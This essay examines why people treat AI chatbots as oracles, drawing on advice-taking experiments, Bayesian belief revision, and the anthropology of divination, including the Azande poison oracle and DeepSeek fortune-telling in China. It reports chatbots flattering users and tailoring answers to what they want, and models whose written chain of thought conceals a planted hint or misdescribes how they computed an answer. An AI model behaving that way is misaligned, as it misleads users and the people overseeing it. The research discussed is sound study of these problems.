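# How AI Chatbots Come to Be Treated as Oracles, and What This Does to Users' Beliefs

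## What oracular authority is and how belief change is measured

AI chatbots are programs that answer questions in ordinary language. More than a billion people use one each month, often for coding, drafting or looking things up. Some of their questions are personal, such as what a partner's silence means, whether it was wrong to lose one's temper, or which of two cities to move to. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compares such questions with those that Greeks took to the oracle at Delphi and medieval rulers put to their astrologers. The paper's first example is a person wondering whether to quit a job.

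Suppose a woman tells a chatbot about her job, her savings and a tentative offer of freelance work, and asks whether she should quit. The chatbot replies that she should. It tells her that her savings will last seven months, that her manager is unlikely to change, and that she should give notice once her March bonus arrives. She starts writing her resignation letter without asking anyone else or knowing how the chatbot reached its recommendation.

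The chatbot has *oracular authority* for her on this question. A user gives a source this authority when its answer settles a question for them even though they cannot, or do not, check how the source reached it. Her message was an *oracle request* because it asked the chatbot to supply a decision, when she could have asked for material for her own thinking, such as the usual reasons people regret leaving. Asking for an interpretation, a judgment or a personal text would also count. The reply was an *oracular answer* because it supplied the decision directly. An oracle request does not guarantee authority, since people sometimes ask for a verdict and then ignore it. Cheng and colleagues can count requests in conversation logs, but they point out that it is often unclear from such logs whether the user followed the advice.

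### Use, trust, persuasion and authority

Writing about chatbots often conflates use, trust, persuasion and authority. This woman uses the chatbot by sending it messages. She may trust it, meaning that she expects it to help her in a matter where she could get hurt. The reply may persuade her, resulting in *belief revision*, a change in what she believes, or how confidently, after new information. She may also grant the chatbot authority by letting its answer settle the question.

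Most of these can occur without the others. A programmer may use a chatbot all day and trust nothing it produces until the tests pass. Someone who checks an argument step by step and accepts it has changed her mind, but the chatbot's authority played no part, because the same argument would have persuaded her from any source. A person who cannot choose between two flats might treat the chatbot's pick as final, as they would a coin toss, without believing that the flat is better.

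*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) measured trust in an adviser separately from the adviser's effect on a decision about real money. Participants were entered in a lottery for £97 and said how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant and some had no discussion. Participants rated the AI adviser as more trustworthy than the human one and its advice as more convincing, both by large margins of about 0.9 standard deviations. But donations did not differ significantly between the groups, averaging £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with no advice. The evidence for no difference between AI advice and no advice was weak, at about 2.4 to 1.

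The chat logs point to a possible reason. When advisers named a sum, the AI's average was £36.70 and the humans' was £35.90. But when the researchers asked the same model directly what to donate, it chose the full £97 in all twenty queries. Maier and colleagues conclude that the model had adapted to the users' own perspective in conversation. If an adviser shifts its advice towards what the user already thinks, following that advice changes the user's view little, however convincing it feels.

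Whether people act on advice is also a poor guide to authority. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 2,302 people in the UK. About 75% of those who had talked with GPT-4o for twenty minutes about health, careers or relationships reported two to three weeks later that they had followed its advice (64.8% for careers). But 59.5% of a control group, who had only chatted about their hobbies, also reported following advice from the conversation. The trial shows that the advice had some effect beyond that baseline, but not why people followed it. A user may comply because the chatbot's word is enough for her, because the reasons were good, or because she meant to do it anyway.

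### Why the user cannot inspect the process

A chatbot generates its replies with a large language model, a network of simple computing units. Developers train this network rather than writing its rules by hand. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they first expose the model to billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between units whenever the model makes mistakes. They then train it further, often by rewarding outputs that people prefer. The result is a very large set of numbers. When a user sends a message, the model computes a next word from the conversation so far, adds it, and repeats until the reply is complete.

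*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that a model performs billions of computations for each word it writes, and that the strategies encoded in them are "inscrutable" even to its developers. So there is no record of the considerations behind "you should leave" that the woman could read.

Many chatbots now write out a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before the answer, but this text may not match the process that produced the answer. When Anthropic's researchers asked a Claude model how it had added 36 and 59, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. Their tracing tools showed two computations running in parallel, one approximating the sum and the other fixing its last digit. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collects many such mismatches. In one study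 it reviews, researchers planted an answer in the prompt. The models usually chose it and produced reasoning to support it, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the planted answer only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Both models date from early 2025, and the paper cites a caution that tests of this type can overstate the problem.

A model's written reasons can still help a user learn how it tends to behave. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a looser test, whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answer to a related question, and reports that models' explanations do. But an explanation still doesn't show the computation behind an answer, so the woman can only weigh the reasons in the reply she received as she would weigh reasons from anybody.

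Often a person doesn't need to inspect the process because errors show in the result, as when code fails to run or a sum does not balance. The job question can't be checked this way. She will never see how the year would have gone if she had stayed, and as Cheng and colleagues observe, questions like hers depend partly on the asker's own values and have no agreed right answer to check the reply against.

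### Source effects and content effects

The reasons in the reply could have changed her belief, and so could the fact that they were presented as a chatbot's output. The *source effect* is the part of a belief change due to who or what the person thinks is speaking, with the words held fixed. The *content effect* is the part due to the words, whoever the person thinks is speaking. To estimate the source effect, an experimenter gives two groups the same text, labeled as coming from different sources, and compares how much each group's beliefs change. To estimate the content effect, the experimenter keeps the label the same and changes the text.

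A source effect can have more than one cause. People might revise their beliefs more when an answer is labeled "AI" because they think AI systems are more accurate, or because the label impresses them for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Yuan, Allott and Kissine, in *Belief Revision in Human-LLM Communication*, designed an experiment to separate these causes. Participants judge general-knowledge statements true or false, then see an AI answer and a human answer that contradict each other, and choose between them. One group learns that the AI is more accurate, another that the human is, and a third hears nothing about accuracy. If people care only about accuracy, they should choose the AI when it has the stated advantage as often as they choose the human when the human has the same advantage, so any difference between the two rates is a response to the label.

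### Weight of advice

The commonest measure of how far advice moves someone comes from experiments in which a participant estimates a quantity, sees an adviser's estimate and then gives a final one. The *weight of advice* is the share of the distance that the participant covers:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the woman guesses that 40% of people who go freelance in her trade are still freelance two years later. The chatbot estimates 80%, and she revises her guess to 60%. Her weight of advice is (60 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it fully.

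*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. Participants moved their estimates 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. This description was the only unique predictor the researchers found; age, gender and culture had no detectable influence. The researchers treat 50% as a rational benchmark, because the average of two independent, well-meant estimates is usually more accurate than either. That benchmark suits an adviser roughly as good as oneself, but a much better adviser deserves more weight.

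These averages are well below 1, and so is the 0.38 that *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports for an enterprise AI adviser on forecasting tasks. Some people may still treat the adviser as an oracle, because very different behaviour can produce the same average. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) points out that someone who ignores the advice 70% of the time and adopts it completely the other 30% averages 0.3 without ever compromising. Earlier research had found weights clustered at 0, 0.5 and 1. In the 2024 paper's own experiment, 89 people estimated the mix of coloured dots on a screen with a bot's help. Most of them did average their estimates with the bot's, but they saw the true answer after every trial. If oracular authority exists on some questions and not others, it would show up as many weights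 near 1 on those questions, so the whole distribution matters more than its mean.

The measure has other limits. A low weight does not necessarily mean a low opinion of the source, since *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* attributes low weights to people's confidence in their first answer as well as to their lack of trust in the advice. The weight is also undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because the denominator is zero. If a chatbot tells the woman what she already believes, she may become far more certain of it, but the formula cannot measure that change.

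### How assumed reliability drives revision

Bayes' rule, the standard rule in probability theory for updating a belief on new evidence, shows why the same words can move two people so differently. Let *p* be the probability a person gives to a claim beforehand, and *r* the reliability she assumes in the source, meaning the chance that it answers a yes-or-no question correctly. If the source answers "yes", her new probability should be

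p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × (1 − r))

The numerator is the chance that the claim is true and the source's answer is yes. The second term in the denominator is the chance that the claim is false and the source's answer is still yes.

If she starts at *p* = 0.3, she thinks leaving would probably be a mistake. If she assumes a reliability of 0.9, a "yes" raises her belief to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07), or about 0.79, so she now thinks leaving is probably right. If she assumes a reliability of 0.6, the same "yes" raises it only to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.28), or about 0.39. At 0.5, the answer is no more informative than a coin toss, so her belief doesn't change. Below 0.5, she should treat a "yes" as evidence for "no".

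People also judge a source by what it says. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) describes a model in which a source either reports the truth or answers at random. In this model, a listener should trust a source more after it tells her something she already thought likely, and less after it tells her something she thought unlikely. For example, she might think there is an 80% chance that the source is a truth-teller and a 30% chance that a claim is true. If the source says the claim is true, she should become more confident in the claim but lower the chance that the source is a truth-teller to about 71%. If she had given the claim a 70% chance, the same answer would have raised the source's chance to about 85%.

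People seem to reason roughly this way. In experiments by Collins and colleagues, participants rated claims such as "One of the best remedies against a severe cough is valium" before and after learning that a nurse or a drug addict had made them. Other participants rated how reliable the speakers were. Claims were more convincing when they came from reliable speakers, and speakers seemed less reliable after making unexpected claims.

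*Argument Content and Argument Source* (2009) uses the Bayesian approach to predict that content and source interact, so their effects do not simply add up. In the example, raising assumed reliability from 0.6 to 0.9 increases the final belief of someone who starts at 0.3 by 40 percentage points. If the reasons in the message have already brought her to 0.95, the same change adds only about 3. This complicates the measurement of source effects, because a small effect in an experiment may mean only that the arguments were strong enough to persuade people regardless of who made them.

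### When deference is warranted

Jumping from 0.3 to 0.79 on a single word is the correct response if the source really is right nine times in ten, even though it looks gullible. The error comes when assumed and actual reliability differ. If the source is right only six times in ten, 39% of the claims like this one to which it answers "yes" will be true, but she will hold each of them with 79% confidence, so her deference is unwarranted. The reverse mistake is to treat a source of reliability 0.9 as though it were 0.6, which leaves her doubtful when she has good grounds to change her mind.

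Deferring corrects neither mistake. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (2026), an analysis of AI labels that rate the credibility of online posts, formalises this. In its behavioural model, a user weighs the AI's signal and her own impression by the log-odds she assigns to each, meaning the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. The AI's signal can determine her decision once its perceived log-odds are at least as large as those of her own impression, whatever the AI's true accuracy. If she thinks she is right 70% of the time and the AI 90%, she compares about 0.85 with about 2.2 and goes with the AI.

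Philosophers usually build actual superiority into the idea of an authority on matters of fact. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, works from a definition on which the person must *truly* believe the source able to help her, and the source must in fact be substantially better placed than she is. Oracular authority carries no such condition, and a fortune-teller can have it. Lange holds that a user should by default defer strongly to an AI system that meets the stricter definition, while treating its output as one reason among her own (the rival view, preemption, would have it replace them). She should withhold or revisit that deference if

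- the question lies outside the domain in which the system has proved itself;
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable authority disagrees;
- she has reasons of her own that the system plausibly did not consider.

At least the first of these problems applies to the woman with the letter of resignation, since it is hard to say what would count as a track record on other people's career decisions. The last may apply too, if she left out something about her life when she typed her question. The advice may still have been good, but we can't simply assume that the chatbot is as accurate on her question as it is on questions with an answer key.

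### Four accounts of the authority

People may credit a chatbot with so much reliability, or let it settle a question without estimating its reliability, for several reasons. One account compares chatbots to diviners' oracles, whose verdicts carry weight because the procedure makes them seem not to come from anyone with a stake in the answer. The anthropologist Pascal Boyer calls this *ostensive detachment*. Another account is that users look up to the chatbot as they might to a prophet. It draws on the sociologist Max Weber's concept of *charisma*, authority that rests on followers' recognition of extraordinary qualities. A simpler explanation is *automation bias*, in which people follow automated advice, or miss what it fails to flag, instead of checking for themselves. Alternatively, users may be responding sensibly to good arguments and a good record, in which case much of their deference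 is warranted and the comparison with oracles is misleading.

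## The view that chatbots gain authority as diviners' oracles do

Many societies have settled serious questions by procedures that nobody could explain. One of the best-documented cases comes from the Azande of Central Africa, whom the anthropologist Edward Evans-Pritchard studied in the late 1920s. *Witchcraft, Oracles and Magic Among the Azande* (1937) describes how they gave poison to chickens to find out who had committed adultery, who was bewitching a sick relative or whether a journey would be safe. Evans-Pritchard kept a supply of the poison for his own household and found consulting it as satisfactory a way of running his affairs as any other he knew.

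Some anthropologists think people accept a chatbot's answer for much the same reasons the Azande accepted the results of their poison oracle. Whether this comparison holds depends on what those reasons were, and the details of a consultation help show them.

### A consultation with the poison oracle

The poison, which the Azande called *benge*, was a red powder made from a forest creeper. The operator mixed it with water into a paste. A 1927 photograph in the Pitt Rivers Museum's *Consulting the Zande benge oracle* shows an operator named Bandutua sitting on the ground, holding a fowl's beak and pouring the liquid in, while the questioner sits nearby, addressing the poison. According to the museum's notes, people held consultations away from their homes, often at the edge of the fields, to keep the matter secret and to avoid pollution and witchcraft.

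The questioner explained the case to the poison, sometimes for several minutes, and then told it, for example, to kill the fowl if a suspected adulterer was guilty and to spare it if he was innocent. The dose often caused spasms, after which some birds died and others recovered.

After the first bird died, the verdict had to be confirmed with a second. The operator dosed another bird, and the questioner reversed the command, telling the poison to spare this one if it had been right to declare the man guilty. The verdict stood only if one bird died and the other lived. If both died or both lived, the answer was invalid and the Azande had to ask again another time.

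This second test made the procedure hard to rig. Suppose a batch of poison kills a proportion *q* of birds regardless of the question, and the two results are independent. "Guilty" requires a death and then a survival, which has probability *q* × (1 − *q*). "Innocent" requires a survival and then a death, which has the same probability. A strong batch that kills 70% of birds would produce each verdict 21% of the time and no verdict the remaining 58%. An operator who wanted a conviction therefore gained nothing by bringing stronger poison. He would have had to change the dose between the birds, in front of the questioner. This kept the result largely independent of his opinion about the alleged adultery, although it gave no information about whether the adultery had happened.

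The king's authority also backed *benge* verdicts. *Spiders In and Out of Court*, a comparative study of divination, explains that they could be appealed to a higher court and finally to the king's own oracle, which used the same technique as everyone else's. A man who accepted a verdict may therefore have been deferring partly to the king. Chatbots have no equivalent political backing.

*Benge* has since disappeared, but the Azande's demand for an oracle evidently did not depend on that particular poison. Markó reports in *Deaths by guns will never outnumber magic* that they still speak of *benge* sorrowfully but have adopted a neighbouring people's oracle, *dabaya*. Its operator cuts a chicken's throat and reads the answer from where the bird dies and how the carcass lies.

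### Why people believe a verdict

Nineteenth-century anthropologists such as Edward Tylor and James Frazer saw divination as a mistaken attempt at science. Many later scholars didn't want to conclude that practitioners were simply wrong, and looked for social functions instead. George Park (1963) and Victor Turner (1968) were among those who argued that divination settles disputes and reinforces a community's norms. For example, an oracle can end a family's argument over who caused a death. Others pointed to psychological functions, especially relief from anxiety when people have little control over what happens.

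Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) reply in *Divination by Prompt* that divination can perform these functions only if people at least partly believe in it. An accusation from the oracle won't end a family's argument if the family thinks the oracle knows nothing. This reply works well for questions of guilt, but less well for others. Two brothers can let a coin toss decide who inherits the better field without thinking that the coin knows anything, as long as they agree that the toss is fair.

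Ze Hong and Joseph Henrich (2021) develop the idea that people consult diviners because they sincerely want information. They treat divination as a technology for finding things out, and use a formal model to show how people could come to overestimate its accuracy. One cause they identify is that people underreport failures. Suppose a fortune-teller's yes-or-no predictions come true half the time, and that people tell their friends about 80% of the successes but only 20% of the failures. Of the predictions the friends hear about, 80% will have come true. If one of these friends gives a claim a 30% chance and the fortune-teller says "yes", she can apply Bayes' rule correctly to this misleading sample and raise her estimate to about 63%, when it should have stayed at 30%.

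Pascal Boyer, in *Why Divination?* (2020), explains why a diviner's verdict can carry more weight than an ordinary person's opinion. If a neighbour tells you that your cousin caused your illness, you will wonder what the neighbour has against your cousin. Diviners in many cultures go to some trouble to show that their verdicts are not their own, by throwing shells, drawing lots, entering a trance or poisoning a chicken. This is the ostensive detachment mentioned earlier. On his account, it makes a verdict more credible than gossip by removing one of the usual reasons for doubting what people say, namely that they might have an interest in saying it. This works even if nobody is convinced that the procedure is in touch with spirits. It matters most when an answer will benefit some people and harm others. Because the verdict comes from no one in particular, people can also agree on it without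 taking a neighbour's side.

The linguist John Du Bois argued in *Meaning Without Intention* that a verdict can mean something even if nobody is its author. He used divination as a counterexample to the view, often held by philosophers of language, that understanding an utterance involves working out what the speaker intended. Random devices used in divination, he argued, suppress the speaker's intention but leave the meaning in place. The anthropologist Webb Keane and the AI researcher Ambuj Tewari describe a Hindu oracle of this kind in Fortune's *The GPT Oracle* (2026). The user thinks of a question and puts a finger on a random square in a 15-by-15 grid. A fixed counting rule then leads from that square to a verse of the *Ramcharitmanas*, a sixteenth-century retelling of the *Ramayana*. The user reads the verse as an answer, although the poet didn't write it about her problem and no one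 chose it for her.

Boyer's theory and Hong and Henrich's theory are compatible but make different predictions about chatbots. If Boyer is right, a chatbot should lose authority when users notice that its answers serve someone's interests or wishes. If underreported failures are the main cause, a chatbot should lose authority when its failures become as visible as its successes.

### Opacity, certainty and the "godbots"

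Keane and the legal scholar Scott Shapiro made the best-known application of these ideas to AI in *Deus ex machina* (2023). They wrote about "godbots", chatbots that answer moral questions in the voice of Jesus or Krishna, and argued that the temptation to treat AI as superhuman extends well beyond these chatbots. Their first argument was that surprising answers from an inscrutable source can seem like magic. They compared this with divination on the Indonesian island of Sumba, where traditionalists read animal entrails and use a method similar to casting lots. The people of Sumba do not try to explain how this works, and Keane and Shapiro think the mystery is part of its power.

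They also pointed out that a chatbot selects likely words statistically but replies as though there were only one answer. Keane expanded on this in an interview in the University of Michigan's *Are you there, AI?* (2023), where he contrasted chatbots with search engines, whose results at least imply that there are several possible answers and let the user compare them. He added that he can discount a friend's advice because he knows the friend's history and point of view, whereas an algorithm's advice seems to have a "cool, objective superiority" because the people whose writing went into it are out of sight. This is close to Boyer's detachment, although Keane emphasizes the feeling that the AI surpasses humans. He insists that this feeling is enough to give a chatbot authority, and that users don't have to be religious or gullible.

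In an October 2026 Fortune article, Keane and Tewari compare the opacity of AI systems to that of divination by chance. When someone opens the Bible at random for guidance, no one can explain how the chance event is connected to the answer, and this makes the source seem both disinterested and enigmatic. They argue that AI systems are opaque even to their designers, and that this is likewise part of why people see them as having authority. One of their examples is Ask Delphi, a website that gave moral judgments and received 3 million queries within a few weeks in 2021. Its designers said they had not intended it as a moral authority but worried that users might see it as one.

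In 2023 Keane and Shapiro complained that chatbots did not reveal their sources or offer links to alternatives, but the major chatbots can now search the web and cite what they find. A problem with the claim about opacity is that people use many opaque things without revering them. Few drivers could explain how their satnav chooses a route, but they follow it because it usually gets them there. Slot machines are opaque and random, but people don't ask them for advice. Opacity can add to a source's authority only if people already suspect that the source knows something. In the University of Michigan's *Worshiping at the altar of AI*, Keane allows that AI's authority has many sources, and he doesn't claim that opacity is the whole explanation.

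Other anthropologists make the comparison for AI systems that do not converse. Cearns (2026), in *Artificial intelligence*, discusses a British local authority that used machine learning to predict which children were at risk. The software combined records from various public bodies into a profile of each child, and staff disagreed about whether it should inform social workers' decisions or replace them. Cearns likens such systems to divination because they turn uncertainty into a provisional certainty and depend on specialist interpreters and on trust in an opaque process. Unlike *benge*, however, such software has a statistical connection to what it predicts.

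### What "1 in 10 Americans" refers to

According to the full headline of Keane and Tewari's article, 1 in 10 Americans "are reviving the pagan practice of prophecy". The figure comes from a Pew Research Center survey conducted from 17 to 23 February 2026, in which Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (*Americans and AI 2026*, 2026) asked 5,119 US adults about their use of chatbots. Pew's breakdown, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026), shows that 10% had used one "for emotional support or advice" and 4% for companionship. It does not list prophecy, fortune-telling or moral guidance among the uses.

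The article is more careful than its headline. It reports that 10% use chatbots for emotional support or companionship, a figure that combines these two uses and makes no mention of prophecy. The 10% would include somebody who asks a chatbot how to calm down before a job interview, but might leave out somebody who asks it to read her horoscope for fun. The survey therefore doesn't measure how many people treat chatbots as oracles.

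### Fortune-telling with DeepSeek

Some people use chatbots for literal divination, and researchers have studied them most closely in China. Li and colleagues searched Xiaohongshu, a Chinese platform similar to Instagram, for posts that mentioned both the chatbot DeepSeek and *xuanxue*, young Chinese people's general term for mystical practices. They collected 232 posts and 23,340 comments published up to 10 April 2025, and later added a small hand-picked sample from the rest of the year. They also interviewed 26 users and 6 professional diviners.

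A typical prompt tells DeepSeek that it is a master of *Bazi*, a traditional system that derives a person's fate from the year, month, day and hour of birth. The user supplies these details and tells the chatbot to follow the theory strictly. Some users name several traditions in one prompt. One combined *Bazi*, tarot, astrology and the *Yijing* (I Ching) to ask how many past lives she had lived. In most topics, people requested or shared prompts in 10% to 25% of comments. They exchanged corrections much as programmers do when debugging code.

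Apart from general fortune readings, the most common subjects were romance (3,411 posts and comments) and jobs, study and exams (3,195). Another 1,470 concerned video games, whose players asked for the luckiest minute to pay for a random draw. Many interviewees started out of curiosity, because DeepSeek was free and they kept seeing the prompts in their feeds. Others started because they were anxious about an exam or a relationship. Interviewees also liked the privacy. One said that asking a human diviner means owing a favour or paying money, whereas DeepSeek keeps the matter confidential. The Azande sought similar privacy by consulting their oracle at the edge of the fields.

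To measure belief, the researchers had another version of DeepSeek rate each post and comment on a five-point scale. In a sample of 224, its ratings showed moderate to substantial agreement with those of human coders. About 43% of the posts and comments expressed belief in the accuracy of the readings, 18% expressed disbelief and 39% were neutral or unclear. Of those that took a position, about 70% expressed belief.

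These numbers describe comments rather than people, and sceptics have little reason to read such threads. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and add that users are more likely to post about an astonishing success than a dull failure. Still, the comments show that some users find the readings credible. Others get something from a reading without believing it. A student preparing for the postgraduate entrance exam said that DeepSeek's readings made her less anxious, even though she didn't believe they were real. Her account seems to conflict with the argument that divination comforts people only if they believe in it.

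It is also hard to tell whether these users believe DeepSeek or *Bazi* itself. If a woman already trusts *Bazi* and asks DeepSeek to apply it, the answer's credibility may come from *Bazi*, as Li and colleagues suggest in discussing such prompts. Many complaints fit this interpretation, since users objected that DeepSeek had drawn up the birth chart incorrectly and did not doubt that a correct chart would reveal their fate. The professional diviners went further and said that AI lacks the spiritual power or "energy" that real divination needs. They have a financial interest in saying so, but at least one ordinary user agreed. These people trusted the machine less because it lacked a mysterious source. Other users credited it with being scientific and attached hashtags such as "Algorithm" to their posts.

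### How a general reading becomes a personal one

Many comments that expressed belief described readings that seemed too specific to be luck. One user wrote that DeepSeek had recommended finance-related fields and social media, and that she was studying financial management and ran new media for her student council. Another was amazed that her reading mentioned her change of schools in fourth grade.

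Li and colleagues attribute much of this to the *Barnum effect*, the tendency to accept a general description as a precise account of oneself. The psychologist Bertram Forer demonstrated it in a classroom experiment published in 1949. He gave his students a personality test and then handed each of them a supposedly individual analysis. They all received the same text, which included statements that they were self-critical and had unused potential. On average, they rated its accuracy at about 4.3 out of 5.

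The detail about the change of schools needs another explanation, because it is not true of everyone. A long reading contains many guesses, and the user searches her life for matches afterwards. If a reading contains twenty independent guesses, each with a 10% chance of being right, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The user remembers the guess that fits, and may tell her friends about it, but forgets many of the others. A language model is well suited to producing such readings because it can write pages of fluent detail around a birth date and whatever else the user mentions.

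Neither process requires the user to think DeepSeek is an oracle. Forer's students believed they were reading the results of a psychological test. The Barnum effect can therefore explain why a reading seems accurate, and a user who has been impressed several times may start to defer to DeepSeek, but the effect doesn't explain why she first consulted it.

### Do the readings change anyone's mind?

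A second Chinese study, *Understanding Fortunetelling with Large Language Models in China* (Lin, Li and colleagues, July 2026), asked users directly about their beliefs and decisions. The researchers coded 1,045 posts by hand and interviewed 20 users. Their results suggest that people can enjoy AI fortune-telling without fully trusting it. About 61% of the posts were positive about it and only 6% were negative. But when the researchers coded credibility separately, 36% of posts were sceptical, 28% expressed trust and 6% expressed outright distrust. Sceptics often wondered whether the model was deliberately saying nice things.

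During the interviews, participants asked a chatbot about something that mattered to them, such as a romance or the fate of a paper, and 17 of them rated their confidence in an outcome from 0 to 100% before and after. The average change was 9.53 points and the largest was 30. Five people's ratings didn't change. If the average includes those five, which would fit whole-number ratings, the other twelve changed theirs by 13.5 points on average. There was no control group, and people might also have changed their ratings after thinking aloud about the question for a few minutes without a chatbot.

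Lin and colleagues conclude that the readings rarely changed what participants decided and mostly affected the timing. One participant postponed a competition and another suspended some investments. A third case resembles that of the woman with the letter of resignation. A participant who was strongly considering leaving a job asked the model about career prospects, was advised not to quit in 2025, and stayed. The researchers count this as reinforcement because the advice matched worries the participant already had. But somebody close to resigning also has reasons to go, and an answer that favours staying may decide the matter. An interview can't show what this person would have done without the reading.

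### Tarot readers and the "objective reading"

Tarot shows ostensive detachment more clearly, because the random draw is separate from the interpretation. The reader shuffles a deck of 78 cards with a question in mind, draws a few and works out what they mean for her situation. For *Interpretive Cultures*, Prock, Epstein and colleagues (2026) interviewed practitioners who use AI to interpret the cards. Prock and colleagues argue that randomness helps give a reading its authority, because the reader doesn't experience the meaning as entirely her own invention and attributes it to chance, the world or some higher force. They compare this with the bird augury of the Kantu' of Borneo, which is designed to minimise any correlation between people's intentions and the signs they observe.

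Three of the researchers give more detail in The Conversation's *How tarot readers are using AI*. They spoke to 12 practitioners about reading tarot for themselves. Someone who asks about a career change might draw the Fool, which suggests a leap into the unknown, and the Ten of Wands, which suggests burnout. The cards could mean that she should leave because something better awaits her, or that the new job will be just as exhausting. Some practitioners asked the AI which meaning was right, to avoid working through the ambiguity. Others used it to find interpretations they had missed, then chose the one that resonated with them.

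Two of the findings fit Boyer's theory closely. Some practitioners asked the AI for an "objective reading" because it appeared to have no personal stake in the answer. Some also treated bizarre outputs and errors like cards drawn at random, as meaningful because no one had intended them. The study had 12 participants, so it can show that some people think this way but not how common it is.

The detachment can also be indirect. Keen (2026), in *An AI Communion of Saints*, discusses the journalist Sam Kestenbaum's reporting on Americans who use ChatGPT to contact spirits. According to Kestenbaum, they see ChatGPT as a faster Ouija board, not as something alive, and attribute its messages to beings that were there all along.

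In most of these cases, though, the detachment comes from the cards, the birth chart or the spirits, which supply the sign. The chatbot replaces the human reader who explains it. A person who asks whether she should quit her job, without mentioning cards or her date of birth, gets her answer from the chatbot alone. Evidence from fortune-telling therefore supports the oracle view less than it first appears to.

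### A source that responds to the asker

The questioner's hopes could not influence the poison. A chatbot computes its reply from the user's words, which often reveal the answer she wants. Lin and colleagues interviewed 20 people, 17 of whom noticed during the trial that the model was tailoring its responses to their tone and expectations. It complimented them, or predicted setbacks and then a happy ending. The tarot practitioners spoke of AI's "yes man energy", and Li and colleagues cite research on Chinese users who keep adding context until they receive a fortune they like. Because of this sycophancy, consulting a chatbot is not a detached procedure in Boyer's sense.

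But his theory concerns appearances, and a chatbot may look detached to a user who doesn't notice the tailoring. Keane and Shapiro worry about this because whoever controls a godbot can decide what its god recommends. They report that some Krishna chatbots had already endorsed killing unbelievers and supporting India's ruling party. The company behind a chatbot is also easier to forget than a diviner sitting across the table.

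Users' reactions when they do notice the flattery are therefore a useful test. Two of Lin and colleagues' participants said they would prefer a neutral and objective tone because it would make the results more credible, as Boyer would predict. Two others expected the flattery or readily accepted it, because it gave them confidence and hope. They seem to have wanted encouragement, which a source can provide without having any authority. A better test would compare how much users believe answers they wanted with how much they believe answers they didn't. If apparent detachment matters, users should find unwelcome answers more credible, since they can't dismiss them as attempts to please.

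### An answer that needs no interpreter

Cheng and colleagues also point out that traditional oracles were hard to reach and gave ambiguous answers, so people had to deliberate about what an answer meant, whereas chatbots are always available and cut this deliberation short. The tarot practitioners who asked a chatbot to interpret the Fool and the Ten of Wands skipped the part of the reading in which they would have thought about their own lives.

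The contrast holds for tarot and Delphi but not for every oracle. *Benge* answered yes or no, which left its users about as little to interpret as a chatbot does. They did most of their thinking beforehand, in deciding whom to accuse and how to put the question. Ambiguity can't be essential to an oracle's authority, because one of the most respected oracles in the ethnographic record had so little of it.

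Vagueness can help a source keep its authority, because a vague prophecy can fit almost any outcome. But when DeepSeek told a user that a job offer would arrive by 7 April, she could return on 8 April and report that it was wrong. If chatbots keep their authority despite such specific errors, something other than vagueness must explain it.

### A source that is often right

The most serious difficulty with this view is that theories of divination explain why people believe procedures that have no connection with the truth, whereas a chatbot's answers often do have one. The chatbot has learned from an enormous amount of human writing, and when a user asks it for a train route, a recipe or a correction to her code, she can often see that the answer works. If she then trusts its opinion about her job, she may be generalising from its record, which could be a mistake but doesn't require any mystical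 belief.

Chatbots and divination are also used differently. Keane and Shapiro note that people on Sumba do not use divination for ordinary technical or agricultural questions, but turn to it in uncertain and troubling circumstances, especially moral or political ones. Chatbot users consult the same source for both kinds of question. In the Pew survey, 42% of American adults had used a chatbot to search for information and 38% of employed adults had used one for tasks at work, compared with the 10% who had used one for emotional support or advice. A diviner on Sumba therefore can't earn a client's trust with good advice on irrigation and then rely on that trust when the client asks about a feud.

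Keane himself gives a reason for trusting chatbots that has little to do with mystery. In the University of Michigan interview, he suggests that we have come to place great faith in the wisdom of crowds and have projected it onto chatbots, which seem to know more than any one person could. That belief may be exaggerated, but it is about accuracy. In Hong and Henrich's view, the Azande likewise used an oracle because they thought it worked. On this reading, people trust both oracles and chatbots because they think each has a good record, and the two differ mainly in how good that record is.

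The oracle view needs something more to set it apart, and ostensive detachment and opacity are the best candidates. Researchers could test both by giving people the same answers with the same record of accuracy, while varying whether the source seems to have a stake in the matter and how much people can see of how it works. If the oracle view is correct, people should defer more to the source that seems disinterested, and Keane's version implies that they should also defer more to the one whose workings they can't see. The studies of Chinese fortune-telling and tarot varied neither. They show that some people talk about chatbots as they might talk about an oracle, but not how much this resemblance contributes to their deference.

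## The view that chatbots gain authority as charismatic leaders do

Admirers of the German poet Stefan George called him "Master". One of them, Ernst Glöckner, recalled that at their first meeting he kissed the hand George offered him and asked, "Master, what shall I do?" Glöckner was asking as people ask an oracle, but he wanted the answer because it would come from George, not from a detached procedure.

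The sociologist Max Weber met the poet George in 1910. According to Zadeh's *The Secret History And Strange Future Of Charisma*, Weber did not share George's beliefs but was fascinated by his hold over his followers. He described that hold as *charisma*, then an obscure theological word for a gift of grace, and later applied the word to prophets, shamans, war heroes and revolutionaries. Some scholars now apply it to chatbots.

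### Weber's theory

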